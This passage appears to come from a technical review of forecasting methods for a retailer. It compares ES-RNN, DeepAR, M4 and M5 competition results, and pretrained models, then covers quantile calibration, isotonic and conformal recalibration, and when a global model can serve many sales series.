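Smoothing reduced the error of five methods by 9–13% and slightly increased that of the sixth. The first four methods, which all average past years that resemble the latest one, were then slightly more accurate than the hybrid. But the hybrid had the best average rank across countries on MAPE, which suggests that a few large errors raised its average. In Great Britain, for instance, demand rose in 2014 after falling for several years, and the hybrid's error of 8.52% was the largest of any model. With only one test year and 35 related series, the differences among the leading methods are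 too small to show which is best.

In the second study, on ES-dRNN, Smyl and colleagues test the hybrid itself without smoothing. They forecast the next day's hourly demand for the same number of countries, training on data from 2016 and 2017 and testing on 2018. The model has a seasonal factor for each of the 168 hours of the week, so these factors also capture the daily pattern. The network forecasts the next 24 hours from the past 168.

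ES-dRNN divides each window by its average instead of the smoothed level used in ES-RNN, so the level affects the inputs only through the seasonal factors. Its new recurrent cell uses both the previous day's state and one from several days earlier, whereas the dilated cells in ES-RNN use only the earlier state.

A single ES-dRNN network had a MAPE of 2.36%, and an ensemble averaging the forecasts of 100 networks had a MAPE of 2.23%. The best of the 13 baselines, a general regression network, had 2.48%, compared with 2.76% for an LSTM, 3.11% for exponential smoothing and 3.30% for ARIMA. The ensemble was the most accurate model in 33 of the 35 countries.

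Smyl and colleagues then removed parts of the model one at a time:

| Version of the ensemble | MAPE |
|---|---|
| Full model | 2.227% |
| LSTM cell in place of the new cell | 2.245% |
| No exponential smoothing | 2.267% |
| No calendar or level inputs | 2.286% |
| No calendar, level or seasonal inputs | 2.345% |

Without exponential smoothing, the error rose by only 1.8%, and the model was still more accurate than every baseline. In a country that uses 10,000 megawatt-hours in a typical hour, the average error would rise from about 223 to 227 megawatt-hours. Averaging 100 networks instead of using one had about three times as large an effect. The 1.8% may overstate the benefit of smoothing, because Smyl and colleagues chose the settings for the full model and may not have retuned them for the version without smoothing.

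Smoothing probably helped less here than in the monthly study because other parts of the model could serve the same purpose. Last week's average predicts tomorrow's level well, while average demand for the whole of next year is much harder to predict. The network also received the day of the week and the week of the year as inputs. The M4 series had no dates, so ES-RNN relied mainly on the smoothing formulas for seasonal information, and removing them might have reduced accuracy more. The retailer's data also have dates, so they are closer to the electricity case.

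### ES-RNN on shorter M4 series

*Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (Häußer, 2026) compared ES-RNN with other methods on 2,400 monthly and 1,200 quarterly M4 series, drawn at random from those with at most 20 years of data. Many businesses have similarly short histories. The study's main subject is the echo state network, a recurrent network whose internal weights are random and stay fixed. Training fits only the final layer, by a form of linear regression, and takes less than half a second per series.

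The table shows OWA for some of the methods. TBATS is an extension of exponential smoothing with more flexible seasonal patterns.

| Method | Monthly | Quarterly |
|---|---|---|
| ES-RNN | 0.858 | 0.883 |
| TBATS | 0.898 | 0.921 |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.916 | 0.900 |
| ARIMA | 0.914 | 0.917 |
| Echo state network | 0.918 | 0.910 |
| Feed-forward network | 1.599 | 1.512 |
| Recurrent network | 1.617 | 1.539 |

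ES-RNN was the most accurate method at both frequencies, but on quarterly data it beat exponential smoothing by only 2%, and its MASE was not significantly different from the echo state network's.

Häußer used the forecasts from Smyl's M4 submission and did not retrain the model. The study therefore shows that ES-RNN's original success extended to shorter series, but it does not test the model on unseen data. The study also leaves out N-BEATS and other newer networks.

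The results for the last two networks in the table, which were benchmarks in M4, may be the most informative. Statistical methods had already removed the trend and season from their data, yet both networks did far worse than the naive benchmark. This preparation was not enough to make a network accurate when it was trained on a single short series. The echo state network was also trained on one series at a time, without seasonal adjustment, but did much better, possibly because the regression that fits its final layer penalises large weights, which limits overfitting. ES-RNN differs from the last two networks in several ways, including training across series and averaging many forecasts, so its lead over them does not measure what smoothing contributes.

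### Retail sales in M5

The M5 competition of 2020 came much closer to the retailer's problem. Its 42,840 series recorded daily unit sales of 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores. Contestants had to forecast 28 days ahead. Of these series, 30,490 were for one product in one store, and many of those had frequent zeros. The rest were totals by product, department, store, state and so on, up to sales across all ten stores. Unlike in M4, contestants knew the dates, prices and special events.

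Gradient-boosted trees won the accuracy track. This method builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it, and can easily use prices and calendar information. The winning entry averaged several such models, trained across many series, and beat the best benchmark by 22.4%. That simpler benchmark, which forecast each product in each store with exponential smoothing and added up the results, still beat more than 90% of the teams.

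The next two entries used neural networks. The runner-up used N-BEATS forecasts of total sales to adjust forecasts from boosted trees. Yunho Jeon and Sihyeon Seong came third by averaging forecasts from 43 LSTM networks based on DeepAR. They used a Tweedie distribution and trained the networks on sampled values instead of only real past sales. Their result shows that a DeepAR-style model can compete with the best methods on retail data, though theirs used a large ensemble and a modified training procedure. None of the top three entries was a hybrid like ES-RNN.

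In a separate uncertainty track, entrants forecast nine quantiles of every series, and boosted trees won that as well. M5 did not compare any network with and without smoothing, so its rankings provide little evidence about whether ES-RNN needed its smoothing formulas. They do show that the M4 ranking was a poor predictor of which methods would win on retail data with prices and dates.

The winner's margin in the accuracy track also depended on the level of aggregation. Its error was less than half the benchmark's for total sales across all the stores, but only about 3% lower for individual products in individual stores. Daily sales of a single item are mostly random, which limits how well any model can predict them. When sales are added together, the random variation largely cancels out and the shared effects of holidays and weekdays remain. A retailer planning staff or warehouse space could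 therefore gain far more from a better model than one deciding how many units of each item to send to each store.

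## Checking whether the stated uncertainty is right

A retailer that stocks to the 0.9 quantile expects demand to exceed its stock in one week out of ten. Pinball loss and competition rankings can't be used to check this, because they combine calibration with sharpness. The retailer has to count how often demand was at or below the forecast quantile in a backtest, first across all the forecasts and then within subsets of them, since errors in different subsets can cancel out.

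### Measuring coverage

Over $N$ items and a horizon of $H$ weeks, the coverage of the forecast quantile $\hat y(q)$ is

$$\text{coverage}(q)=\frac{1}{NH}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbf 1\{y_{i,n+k}\le \hat y_{i,n+k}(q)\}.$$

The retailer should compute coverage at $q = 0.1, 0.2, \dots, 0.9$ and at any other quantile level it uses to set orders, then plot coverage against $q$. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal.

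The shape of the curve helps identify what is wrong. Suppose demand is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20.

| Forecast | Coverage at 0.1 | At 0.5 | At 0.9 | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 50% | 90% | On the diagonal |
| Over-confident (standard deviation of 10) | 26% | 50% | 74% | Too flat |
| Under-confident (standard deviation of 40) | 1% | 50% | 99% | Too steep in the middle |
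| Biased (mean of 110) | 22% | 69% | 96% | Above the diagonal throughout |

When the forecast distribution has the wrong shape, the pattern is less regular. The curve is often close to the diagonal in the middle but departs from it at the ends.

Slow-selling items need a different check, because even a perfect forecast can look wrong. For the spare part that sells nothing in six weeks out of ten, the true 0.1 quantile is 0, so 60% of outcomes are at or below it rather than 10%. The usual remedy is to draw a random number for each week between $F(y-1)$ and $F(y)$, where $y$ is the number of units sold and $F(y)$ is the forecast probability of selling at most $y$. A histogram of these numbers is flat if the forecast is correct and U-shaped if it is over-confident, because too many outcomes fall at the extremes. For the spare part, DeepAR's negative binomial would put 60% of the numbers between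 0 and 0.33 and the rest between 0.87 and 0.91, so the histogram would clearly not be flat.

The coverage estimate is also less precise than one might expect from the number of forecasts. Five cutoffs, eight weeks and 5,000 items give 200,000 outcomes. If these were independent, the standard error of coverage at 0.9 would be less than 0.1 percentage points. But they come from only 40 different weeks, and a heatwave or a holiday affects many items at once. The actual standard error is somewhere between that figure and the nearly 5 points it would be if all items always moved together.

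### Breaking coverage down

The first breakdown is by forecast step, because a model's intervals can be too wide for next week and too narrow for week eight. *Fourier-Enhanced Recurrent Neural Networks for Electrical Load Time Series Downscaling* (2025) gives a similar breakdown by hour for a recurrent network's 95% intervals. For one American utility, an average of 5.1% of outcomes fell outside the intervals, close to the intended 5%, but the share ranged from 1.4% to 12.9% depending on the hour. Each hour had only 70 tests, with between 1 and 9 misses where 3.5 were expected, so some of the spread is probably luck.

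Coverage can also be checked separately for each type of series. *Don't Learn the Shape* (2026) reports the coverage of one method's 90% intervals on seven data sets. It was 89% for hospital data, 78% for road traffic and 99.6% for exchange rates. Widening every interval would improve the coverage for traffic, but it would make the exchange-rate intervals, which are already too wide, even wider.

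Third, the retailer sorts the forecasts by their predicted 0.9 quantile, divides them into five groups and computes coverage in each. Sorting by actual sales instead would introduce the selection bias that distorts checks on past best sellers.

A model whose intervals alternate between too wide and too narrow can have perfect average coverage, so coverage is also worth checking over time. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) computes coverage over a rolling window of 100 steps for this reason.

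A retailer that orders for eight weeks at a time should repeat these checks on eight-week totals. *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts* shows why, though it sums over places instead of weeks. Its one-week-ahead forecasts of syphilis cases in individual prefectures were close to calibrated, but its intervals for the national total were too narrow to use. Widening them by a factor estimated from earlier weeks brought their coverage to between 92% and 96%.

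### Calibration error and how it can cancel out

Probabilistic calibration error (PCE) summarises the plot as the average distance between coverage and the stated level. With nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9, it ranges from 0 to 0.5. Adler and colleagues suggest that values below 0.05 are much better than values above 0.15.

With several forecast steps, there is more than one way to take the average. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), published in November, distinguishes three. Write $c_k(q)$ for coverage at step $k$ and $Q$ for the number of levels. The pooled and per-step versions are

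$$\text{PCE}_{\text{pool}}=\frac1Q\sum_q\left|\frac1H\sum_{k=1}^{H}c_k(q)-q\right|,\qquad \text{PCE}_{\text{avg}}=\frac1{QH}\sum_q\sum_{k=1}^{H}\big|c_k(q)-q\big|.$$

The third version, quantile-conditioned calibration error or QCE, also separates forecasts by their predicted value. If $c_k(q\mid\hat y)$ is the coverage among forecasts whose predicted quantile was about $\hat y$, then

$$\text{QCE}_{\text{avg}}=\frac1{QH}\sum_q\sum_{k=1}^{H}E\,\big|c_k(q\mid\hat y)-q\big|.$$

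Taking the worst step instead of the average gives $\text{QCE}_{\max}$. The paper proves that

$$\text{PCE}_{\text{pool}}\le\text{PCE}_{\text{avg}}\le\text{QCE}_{\text{avg}}\le\text{QCE}_{\max}.$$

The proof uses the fact that the absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values. Pooling lets an error at one step offset an opposite error at another. The per-step version prevents this, but errors within a step can still offset each other. Conditioning on the predicted value prevents that too.

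Suppose a retailer forecasts the 0.9 quantile two weeks ahead, and in each week half the forecasts are low and half are high.

| Week | Coverage, low forecasts | Coverage, high forecasts | Coverage, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 60% | 100% | 80% |

Overall coverage is 90%, so the pooled error at this level is 0. Coverage is off by 10 points in each week, so the per-step error is 0.10. In week 2 the two groups are off by 30 and 10 points, an average of 20, so the conditioned error is 0.20 in that week, the worst, and 0.15 over both weeks. The retailer would run out of the low-forecast items four times as often as planned in week 2, and the pooled error would not show this. ES-RNN's 94.8% coverage in M4 was also pooled.

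The conditioned error is harder to estimate. The 2026 paper fits a curve of coverage against predicted value that can only rise, so it can miss cases where coverage falls as the predicted value increases. Noise also inflates the estimate. On data sets with fewer than 50 forecast windows, the conditioned error exceeded the per-step error by 0.063 on average, of which 0.043 was due to estimation noise, according to the paper.

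### Evidence on DeepAR

Few studies have measured DeepAR's coverage, and the ones that did used data unlike the retailer's. Salinas and colleagues published calibration curves for Amazon's products but no summary statistics.

*A Worrying Analysis of Probabilistic Time-series Models for Sales Forecasting* is the closest independent test. Researchers at the South Korean internet company Naver collected 1,725 days of sales from 6,032 online shops and forecast seven days ahead in ten separate test periods. They tried 72 settings each for DeepAR and most of the other models. The last column of the table shows the average $\rho$-risk at the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles.

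| Model | Root mean squared error | Mean absolute percentage error | Quantile loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 72.2 | 26.7% | – |
| Linear regression | 73.2 | 30.0% | – |
| DeepAR | 76.7 | 28.4% | 0.132 |
| DeepState (network and state-space model) | 79.1 | 31.4% | 0.152 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 79.1 | 31.8% | 0.165 |
| Prophet (trend and season regression) | 82.2 | 41.5% | 0.194 |

DeepAR had the lowest quantile loss of the four probabilistic models, 20% below seasonal ARIMA's. A simple feed-forward network gave better point forecasts, though the gap in squared error is small compared with the variation between test periods. The researchers did not measure coverage, so DeepAR's lead could have come from sharper forecasts, better calibration or both. They also kept only shops with sales every day since the start of 2019, which removed the intermittent series whose forecasts are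 hardest to calibrate.

Rangapuram, Gasthaus and colleagues (2023) measured coverage on the San Francisco traffic data in *Deep Non-Parametric Time Series Forecaster*. DeepAR with a Student-t output was less well calibrated than their own model, DeepNPTS, which forecasts by resampling past values. But DeepAR's quantile loss was 28% lower (0.117 against 0.163), so its sharper forecasts more than made up for the poorer calibration. A version of DeepAR with a flexible output distribution was better calibrated than the Student-t version, which suggests that the Student-t was part of the problem. Road occupancy is always between 0 and 1, but a Student-t also gives probability to values outside that range.

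A model that is well calibrated on one data set may be poorly calibrated on another. In *Training-Free Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting with Conformal Seasonal Pools* (2026), DeepNPTS's 95% intervals covered only 66% of outcomes on average.

*DeepLévy* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent figures for DeepAR. It tests DeepAR with six output distributions on Bitcoin returns, COVID-19 cases and simulated data with extreme jumps. The table shows average coverage for three of these distributions.

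| Output distribution | Stated 75% | Stated 90% | Stated 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 75.5% | 86.1% | 93.2% |
| Student-t | 73.4% | 87.6% | 95.4% |
| Mixture of three Student-t | 74.5% | 88.5% | 96.5% |

All three had nearly correct coverage at the 75% level but were much too confident at 99.5%. With the Gaussian, outcomes that should have occurred once in 200 forecasts occurred about once in 15. The real test periods were chosen for their extreme movements, so ordinary sales should give better results. But a retailer that stocks to the 0.99 quantile should check that level separately, because good coverage at 0.75 is weak evidence of good coverage at 0.99.

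Adler and colleagues fitted Gaussian outputs to pretrained models and found what looks like the opposite problem, intervals that were too wide. The Gaussian was also clearly worse calibrated than Student-t, mixture or quantile outputs. The two results are probably compatible, because a few extreme errors inflate a Gaussian's standard deviation, which makes its central intervals too wide while its far tails remain too thin. Adler and colleagues measured only the levels from 0.1 to 0.9, which exclude the far tails.

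Another source of over-confidence is error in the model. *Prediction Inference for Hybrid Models on Realized Volatility Forecasting* (2026), which uses an LSTM to forecast financial volatility, notes that standard prediction intervals contain the true value less often than they should because they leave out uncertainty in the fitted model. DeepAR's sample paths also leave out this uncertainty, since they all come from one set of weights. Pooling the paths of several networks trained from different random seeds would include some of it.

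Coverage on past data also doesn't show how a model reacts to unusual inputs. *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models* (Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues, 2020) showed that small, deliberately chosen changes to the input history can shift the forecasts of models like DeepAR, both for stock trading and for electricity consumption. Random recording errors should do much less harm, since they aren't chosen to shift the forecast. A retailer can roughly gauge its model's sensitivity by altering the last few weeks of sales by a few percent and seeing how far the quantiles move.

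### Two studies of pretrained models

The largest calibration studies cover pretrained forecasting models. In October 2025, Adler and colleagues tested five of them on six data sets and found a probabilistic calibration error (PCE) mostly near or below 0.05. On M5 sales, summed into 70 series by department and store, the pretrained models' PCE ranged from 0.031 to 0.052, compared with 0.108 for N-BEATS with quantile outputs and 0.131 for ARIMA. The exception was monthly patent counts, where every model was poorly calibrated and one pretrained model did worse than both baselines.

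The comparison with ARIMA may make the pretrained models look better than they are. ARIMA can in principle describe independent noise perfectly, but its intervals on simulated noise of this kind were about twice as wide as necessary. This suggests that the study's ARIMA models estimated variance poorly. In the early forecasting competitions, by contrast, classical intervals were too narrow.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* reports less favourable results. It tested 14 pretrained models on 55 data sets from GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark. The table shows six of them.

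| Model | Pooled PCE | Per-step PCE | Conditioned error (QCE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.116 |
| Chronos-Bolt (base) | 0.051 | 0.080 | 0.120 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.064 | 0.092 | 0.123 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.074 | 0.101 | 0.125 |
| Chronos-T5 (base) | 0.102 | 0.124 | 0.149 |
| Sundial | 0.147 | 0.168 | 0.196 |

Averaged across all the models, the per-step error was 40% higher than the pooled error. A small version of Moirai forecast hourly traffic speeds in Seattle with a pooled error of only 0.008, but its coverage was off by up to 38 points at particular hours of the day. The pooled error was small because these errors cancelled out.

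Errors also depended on the predicted value. When the same model predicted peaks in air pollution, 27% of outcomes fell below its 0.1 quantile. When a small Chronos-T5 model predicted congestion, 29% of speeds were above its 0.9 quantile. In these and several other cases, high forecasts were too high and low forecasts too low. A retailer using such a model would overstock the items with the highest forecasts and run out too often of those with the lowest.

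The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. On the pooled measure, the better models in the 2026 study also score about 0.05, and *From Tables to Time* (2025) reported 0.048 for TiRex on 81 tasks from the same benchmark. Most of the difference comes from the stricter measures. Adler and colleagues plotted the error against forecast length and found that it grew, but their headline figures average over steps. The 2026 study also included weaker models, such as Sundial, whose 80% intervals covered only 40% of outcomes. Its data were more varied as well. Some data sets were too small for precise estimates, and others were full of zeros, which inflate coverage errors even for a perfect forecast. The study did not test ARIMA or N-BEATS, so it doesn't contradict the finding that pretrained models are better calibrated than those two.

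Neither study tested DeepAR, so their results may not apply to it. DeepAR learns from the retailer's own items, maximises likelihood under a distribution the forecaster chose, and feeds sampled values back in as inputs. Any of these could make its calibration better or worse than a pretrained model's.

### Recalibrating the quantiles

If a model's 0.9 quantile covers only 80% of outcomes, the retailer can correct it without retraining. Isotonic recalibration works as follows:

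1. Set aside some forecasts whose outcomes are known and that played no part in training.
2. Compute the actual coverage at each stated level.
3. Fit a curve from stated level to actual coverage that never falls.
4. Read the curve backwards. If the 0.96 quantile covered 90% of outcomes, use it whenever the order calls for the 0.9 quantile.

In the 2026 study, this reduced the per-step error for 62% of the combinations of model and data set when the curve came from the earliest 20% of forecasts and the test used later ones. The pooled error fell by 37%, the per-step error by 19% and the conditioned error by 15%. Badly calibrated models improved most. The pooled error fell by 67% when the forecasts were split at random, but that split uses later forecasts to calibrate earlier ones, which a retailer cannot do in practice.

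With enough data and stable conditions, one curve can remove the pooled error, but it can't remove errors that differ between steps. In the two-week example, moving to a higher quantile might raise week 2 from 80% to 90%, but week 1 would stay at 100%. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* proves that the per-step error can't fall below half the original gap between the per-step and pooled errors, or 0.05 in this example. It also constructs cases where removing the pooled error makes the conditioned error much worse. A separate curve for each week would avoid the limit on per-step error, but each curve would have only an eighth of the data.

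Isotonic recalibration also works poorly beyond the levels used to fit it. In the study, isotonic curves fitted on levels from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the average error at the 0.99 quantile from 5.3 to 10.6 points. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth two-parameter curve, reduced it to 2.7. A retailer that needs the 0.99 quantile should include that level when fitting the curve.

For DeepAR, the retailer can apply the same steps directly to the quantiles of eight-week totals. Correcting each week's quantiles separately would not correct the quantiles of the total.

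### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction adjusts an interval by an amount based on past misses. A common version for a 90% interval from $l$ to $u$ has three steps:

1. For each of $n$ held-out forecasts, compute the score $s_i=\max(l_i-y_i,\;y_i-u_i)$. It is positive if the outcome fell outside the interval and negative if it fell inside.
2. Sort the scores and take the one in position $0.9(n+1)$, rounded up. Call it $c$.
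3. Replace each new interval with $[\,l-c,\;u+c\,]$.

With 99 held-out forecasts, $c$ is the 90th smallest score. If $c$ is 7 units, an interval of 80 to 120 becomes 73 to 127. If the original intervals were too wide, $c$ is negative and they shrink. *HealthMamba* (2026), a model of visits to healthcare facilities, gives every outcome inside the interval a score of 0, so its correction can widen intervals but not shrink them. If sales volumes differ greatly between items, the retailer should divide each score by the item's typical sales. Otherwise, the same 7 units would apply to a bestseller and a spare part.

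If the old and new scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the method guarantees average coverage of at least 90%, however poor the model. Isotonic recalibration offers no guarantee this strong. But the guarantee applies only to the average, so coverage could be 95% in ordinary weeks and 50% at Christmas.

Time series violate the exchangeability condition. A large miss this week makes a large miss next week more likely, and demand can change after the held-out period. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, note that even short-range dependence strongly violates exchangeability, although conformal methods often work well on such data. They prove a limit on the loss of coverage that depends on the size of the violation. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, derive similar limits and show how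 dependence changes the uncertainty in observed coverage. Coverage of 85% in a single backtest may therefore be bad luck or a real failure, and the usual formula for independent outcomes does not reliably distinguish the two.

The loss of coverage can be modest. In simulations with strongly autocorrelated errors, the software paper *pyconformal* (2026) found coverage of 85% and 89% for two conformal methods designed for time series, against a target of 90%.

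Results are less dependable with few held-out forecasts. *TEMPER* (2026) started with 90% intervals that covered 54% of outcomes, and used six earlier forecast dates to correct them. The conformal correction raised coverage to 83%, but doubling the width of every interval raised it to 92% and gave a better interval score. The test had only 24 cases, so the difference between 83% and 92% is two cases. Even so, the result is a good reason to compare any correction with a simple one, and to use the interval score as well as coverage.

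The retailer could fit a correction on its first three cutoffs and test it on the last two. That gives 120,000 scores, but from only 24 different weeks. If the sales history starts in January, those weeks run from late March to early September, so they don't include Christmas, when the correction will also have to work.

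## When one model can serve many series, and when it cannot

DeepAR and ES-RNN each share one set of network weights across thousands of series. Salinas and colleagues assumed DeepAR's series would be related, as Amazon's products are. ES-RNN won the M4 competition with shared weights even though many of the series had little in common. Montero-Manso and Hyndman offer an explanation that does not require the series to be similar.

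### One function for thousands of items

Suppose the retailer fits exponential smoothing separately to each of its 5,000 items, producing one forecast from each sales history. A single function can reproduce all of these forecasts, however different the items are. If the histories all differ, the function can be as simple as a lookup table from history to forecast. If two histories are identical, a local method gives both items the same forecast, because it uses only each item's own history.

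A global model needs enough of each item's history as input to distinguish the items. Suppose a sponge and a box of Christmas cards have had identical sales for eight weeks, but the cards sold ten times as many units last December. Local models fitted to the full histories can forecast different December sales for the two items, but a global model that receives only the last eight weeks of sales will give both the same forecast. Global models therefore need a longer memory than the local models they replace, and DeepAR's lagged input from a year earlier is one way to provide it.

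The inputs must also include the item's own past sales. Montero-Manso and Hyndman give the example of a model that predicts sales of ice cream and umbrellas from temperature alone. One function can't predict both well, because the same temperature leads to different sales for each product.

The result shows only that a suitable function exists. That function may be very complicated, and training may not find it. A lookup table, for instance, reproduces this week's forecasts perfectly but has no entries for next week's histories.

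### Why pooling limits overfitting

To compare how well the two approaches should do on new data, Montero-Manso and Hyndman use a standard bound from learning theory. Write $E_{\text{in}}$ for the average error on the training data, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $E_{\text{out}}$ for the expected error on new data. For $K$ independent series, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$E_{\text{out}}<E_{\text{in}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log C+\log(2/\delta)}{2NK}}.$$

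$N$ is the effective number of observations per series, which is lower than the actual number because neighbouring weeks resemble each other. $C$ is the number of sets of forecasting functions the method could have chosen. With 1,000 candidate functions, $C$ is 1,000 for a global method, which picks one function for all the series, and $1{,}000^K$ for a local method, which picks one separately for each of the $K$ series.

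With 5,000 items, an $N$ of 50 and a $\delta$ of 0.05, the square root is about 0.005 for the global method and 0.26 for the local one. Adding more items shrinks the global figure but barely changes the local one. The global method could choose among as many as $1{,}000^{5{,}000}$ functions before its guarantee became as weak as the local method's, because the 5,000 local models, though individually simple, together allow that many combinations.

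For autoregressive models, this implies that a global model can have as many parameters as all the local models combined. If each local model has two parameters, the retailer's 5,000 items allow a global model with 10,000. By the same count, a DeepAR network with 300,000 weights would need 150,000 items. Amazon's largest data set had over three times that many. The bound describes a worst case, so a network that exceeds it can still forecast well, but the retailer has good reason to start with a small network.

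The bound assumes that the series are independent, but holidays and weather affect many of the retailer's items at once, so 5,000 items contain less information than the formula implies. The bound also covers only the average error over the whole collection, and for any single item the local model has the better worst-case guarantee. It does not cover new items or changes in behaviour. Even when the assumptions hold, a better bound does not guarantee a lower error.

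### Experiments with deliberately simple global models

Montero-Manso and Hyndman tested these ideas with crude models, such as a single linear regression on past values shared by every series, with no seasonal adjustment or tuning. On 617 monthly series from the 1982 competition, a shared regression on the last 25 values was more accurate than exponential smoothing, ARIMA or Theta fitted to each series. The regression had 25 coefficients, while the ARIMA models had about 1,600 in total. Using the past 13 months instead of 12 reduced the error by almost 30%, even though the model was given no information about seasonality.

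At least one global linear model also beat the local methods on most of the other collections. On the monthly M3 data, however, the linear model did worse than the local methods, and a global deep network only came close to them. On M4's yearly data, a global model that also used squares and products of past values reached a MASE of 3.01, close to ES-RNN's 2.98.

These comparisons somewhat favour the global models, because they show the test error for every possible memory length, whereas a forecaster has to choose the length in advance. Montero-Manso and Hyndman's check on overfitting does not depend on the best length. The local models fitted the training data more closely than the global ones, but their accuracy dropped more on new data, as the bound predicts.

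Longer memory made forecasts worse on two collections, monthly sales of car parts and weekly profits on a retailer's products. Montero-Manso and Hyndman have no good explanation but note that the series in both are intermittent. Global models with very short memories did much better than local models on both collections. A retailer with many slow-selling items should therefore include short conditioning ranges in its backtests.

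### When the series really do differ

It is rarely clear from real data how similar two series are, so Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2020), in *Global Models for Time Series Forecasting*, simulated series from five processes, ranging from simple linear to chaotic. In some data sets, all 100 series followed exactly the same process, while in others each series had its own coefficients. The table shows average sMAPE for two of the processes. The switching process follows one linear rule or another depending on its own recent values.

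| Simulated data | Recurrent network (global) | Linear (global) | Linear (local) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, identical, 18 values each | 18.1% | 17.7% | 19.5% |
| Linear, identical, 180 values each | 21.2% | 21.1% | 21.2% |
| Linear, different, 180 values each | 20.9% | 21.7% | 20.0% |
| Switching, identical, 60 values each | 20.6% | 21.2% | 23.9% |
| Switching, identical, 240 values each | 23.7% | 24.5% | 25.1% |
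| Switching, different, 240 values each | 25.9% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

On the linear data, pooling helped when the series were short and identical. With 180 values per series, the local models had enough data to match the global ones, and they were the most accurate when the series differed. The recurrent network handled these differences better than the global linear model, which fits the argument that global models can benefit from extra complexity.

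On the switching data, the global network forecast best even when the series differed, because a linear model can't describe the process. Hewamalage and colleagues also fitted a separate switching model to each of the differing series. Although this was the right kind of model, it had the highest error of all, 29.1%, because 240 values were too few to estimate it.

Similarity therefore mattered less than whether each series was long enough to fit a suitable local model. The retailer has 156 weeks per item and doesn't know what process generates its sales, which favours a global model. For global models, it also made little difference whether the data formed one long series or many short ones.

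The simulations had only 100 series per data set, and each network forecast was the median of ten runs. Training and testing the network took three hours on one of the longer switching data sets. Boosted trees took ten seconds and had almost the same error, 23.8% against the network's 23.7%.

### Clustering before training

A retailer could also group similar items and train one model per group. Montero-Manso and Hyndman tested a simple version of this on all 100,000 M4 series, comparing a single model for all the series with separate models for yearly, quarterly, monthly and other data. The models used the last 12 values to forecast one step ahead.

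| Method | MASE |
|---|---|
| ARIMA, local | 0.762 |
| Exponential smoothing, local | 0.764 |
| Linear, one model for all series | 0.928 |
| Linear, one model per frequency | 0.856 |
| Deep network, one model for all series | 0.815 |
| Deep network, one model per frequency | 0.763 |
| Deep network for all series, with frequency and other features as inputs | 0.760 |

Grouping the series by frequency reduced the deep network's error by 6%. Keeping them together and supplying the frequency and other features as inputs reduced it by 7%. The network could use the information that defined the groups while still benefiting from training on all the data.

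Hewamalage and colleagues found something similar with simulated chaotic series that followed four patterns. Labelling each series with its pattern reduced a recurrent network's sMAPE from 38.3% to 36.7%, and that of boosted trees from 37.4% to 37.1%. It did not improve the global linear model, probably because a label can only shift a linear forecast up or down. The labels in this study were always correct, but a retailer has to guess which items behave alike. The study did not test separate models for each group.

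Even random groups can improve accuracy. Montero-Manso and Hyndman split M4's monthly series at random into ten groups and fitted a linear model to each. Together, the ten models were more accurate than both a single linear model for all the series and the local methods. The series within a random group are no more alike than those in the whole collection, so the improvement must have come from having ten times as many coefficients. When clustering improves accuracy, repeating the test with random groups of the same size can show whether similarity was the reason.

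Grouping series by sales volume may not make the groups much more uniform. Salinas and colleagues point out that Amazon's sales approximately follow a power law, so each band of sales volumes would be skewed in much the same way as the full range. It is easier to start with one model that takes the product category as an input, and to try separate models only if forecasts for large groups are still poor.

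### Giving each series some parameters of its own

Some models fall between fully local and fully global, sharing most of their parameters across series but keeping a few for each one. ES-RNN does this with its smoothing coefficients and seasonal factors, and DeepAR does it when every series has its own embedding. With enough series-specific parameters, a global model becomes a set of local ones. Montero-Manso and Hyndman note that a global linear model whose coefficients can all vary by series is the same as a separate linear model for each series.

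Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2026), in *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, measured the effect of adding parameters for each series to global models, using four recent kinds of network. This experiment compared global models with the resulting mixed models and did not include local ones. The table shows the change in squared error for forecasts of the next 96 steps.

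| Data | Transformer | Crossformer | TimeMixer | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use, 321 customers | −10% | −3% | −16% | −10% |
| Weather, 21 variables | −14% | −6% | −8% | −9% |
| Road traffic, 862 sensors | +6% | +5% | 0% | +6% |
| Solar power, 137 plants | −4% | +7% | 0% | −4% |

Giving each series its own parameters reduced the error on electricity and weather data in every case but never helped on traffic data. This pattern makes sense because the weather variables measure different physical quantities, while the traffic sensors all measure the same thing. It is harder to explain why the effect on solar data depended on which network was used.

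Moretti and colleagues argue that published comparisons often mix models that have parameters for each series with models that don't, without saying so, and then credit the difference in results to the architecture. They cite DeepAR as a model with such parameters, but it had them only in its tests on public data, not in those on Amazon's own products.

All the models in this comparison forecast later values of the series they were trained on. This is the easiest setting for per-series parameters, because every series already has them.

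### What the DeepAR and M4 tests covered

A good score on later dates does not show that a model can forecast a product it has never seen, a different company's sales, or sales after a sudden change in the market. The table shows how far the original evaluations tested each of these cases.

| Test | DeepAR | M4 |
|---|---|---|
| Later dates of the same series | Yes, on all five data sets | Yes, on all 100,000 series |
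| New series from the same source | Some new Amazon products, with no separate score | No |
| Series from another source | No | No |
| A changed process | No separate test | Some abrupt changes, with no separate score |

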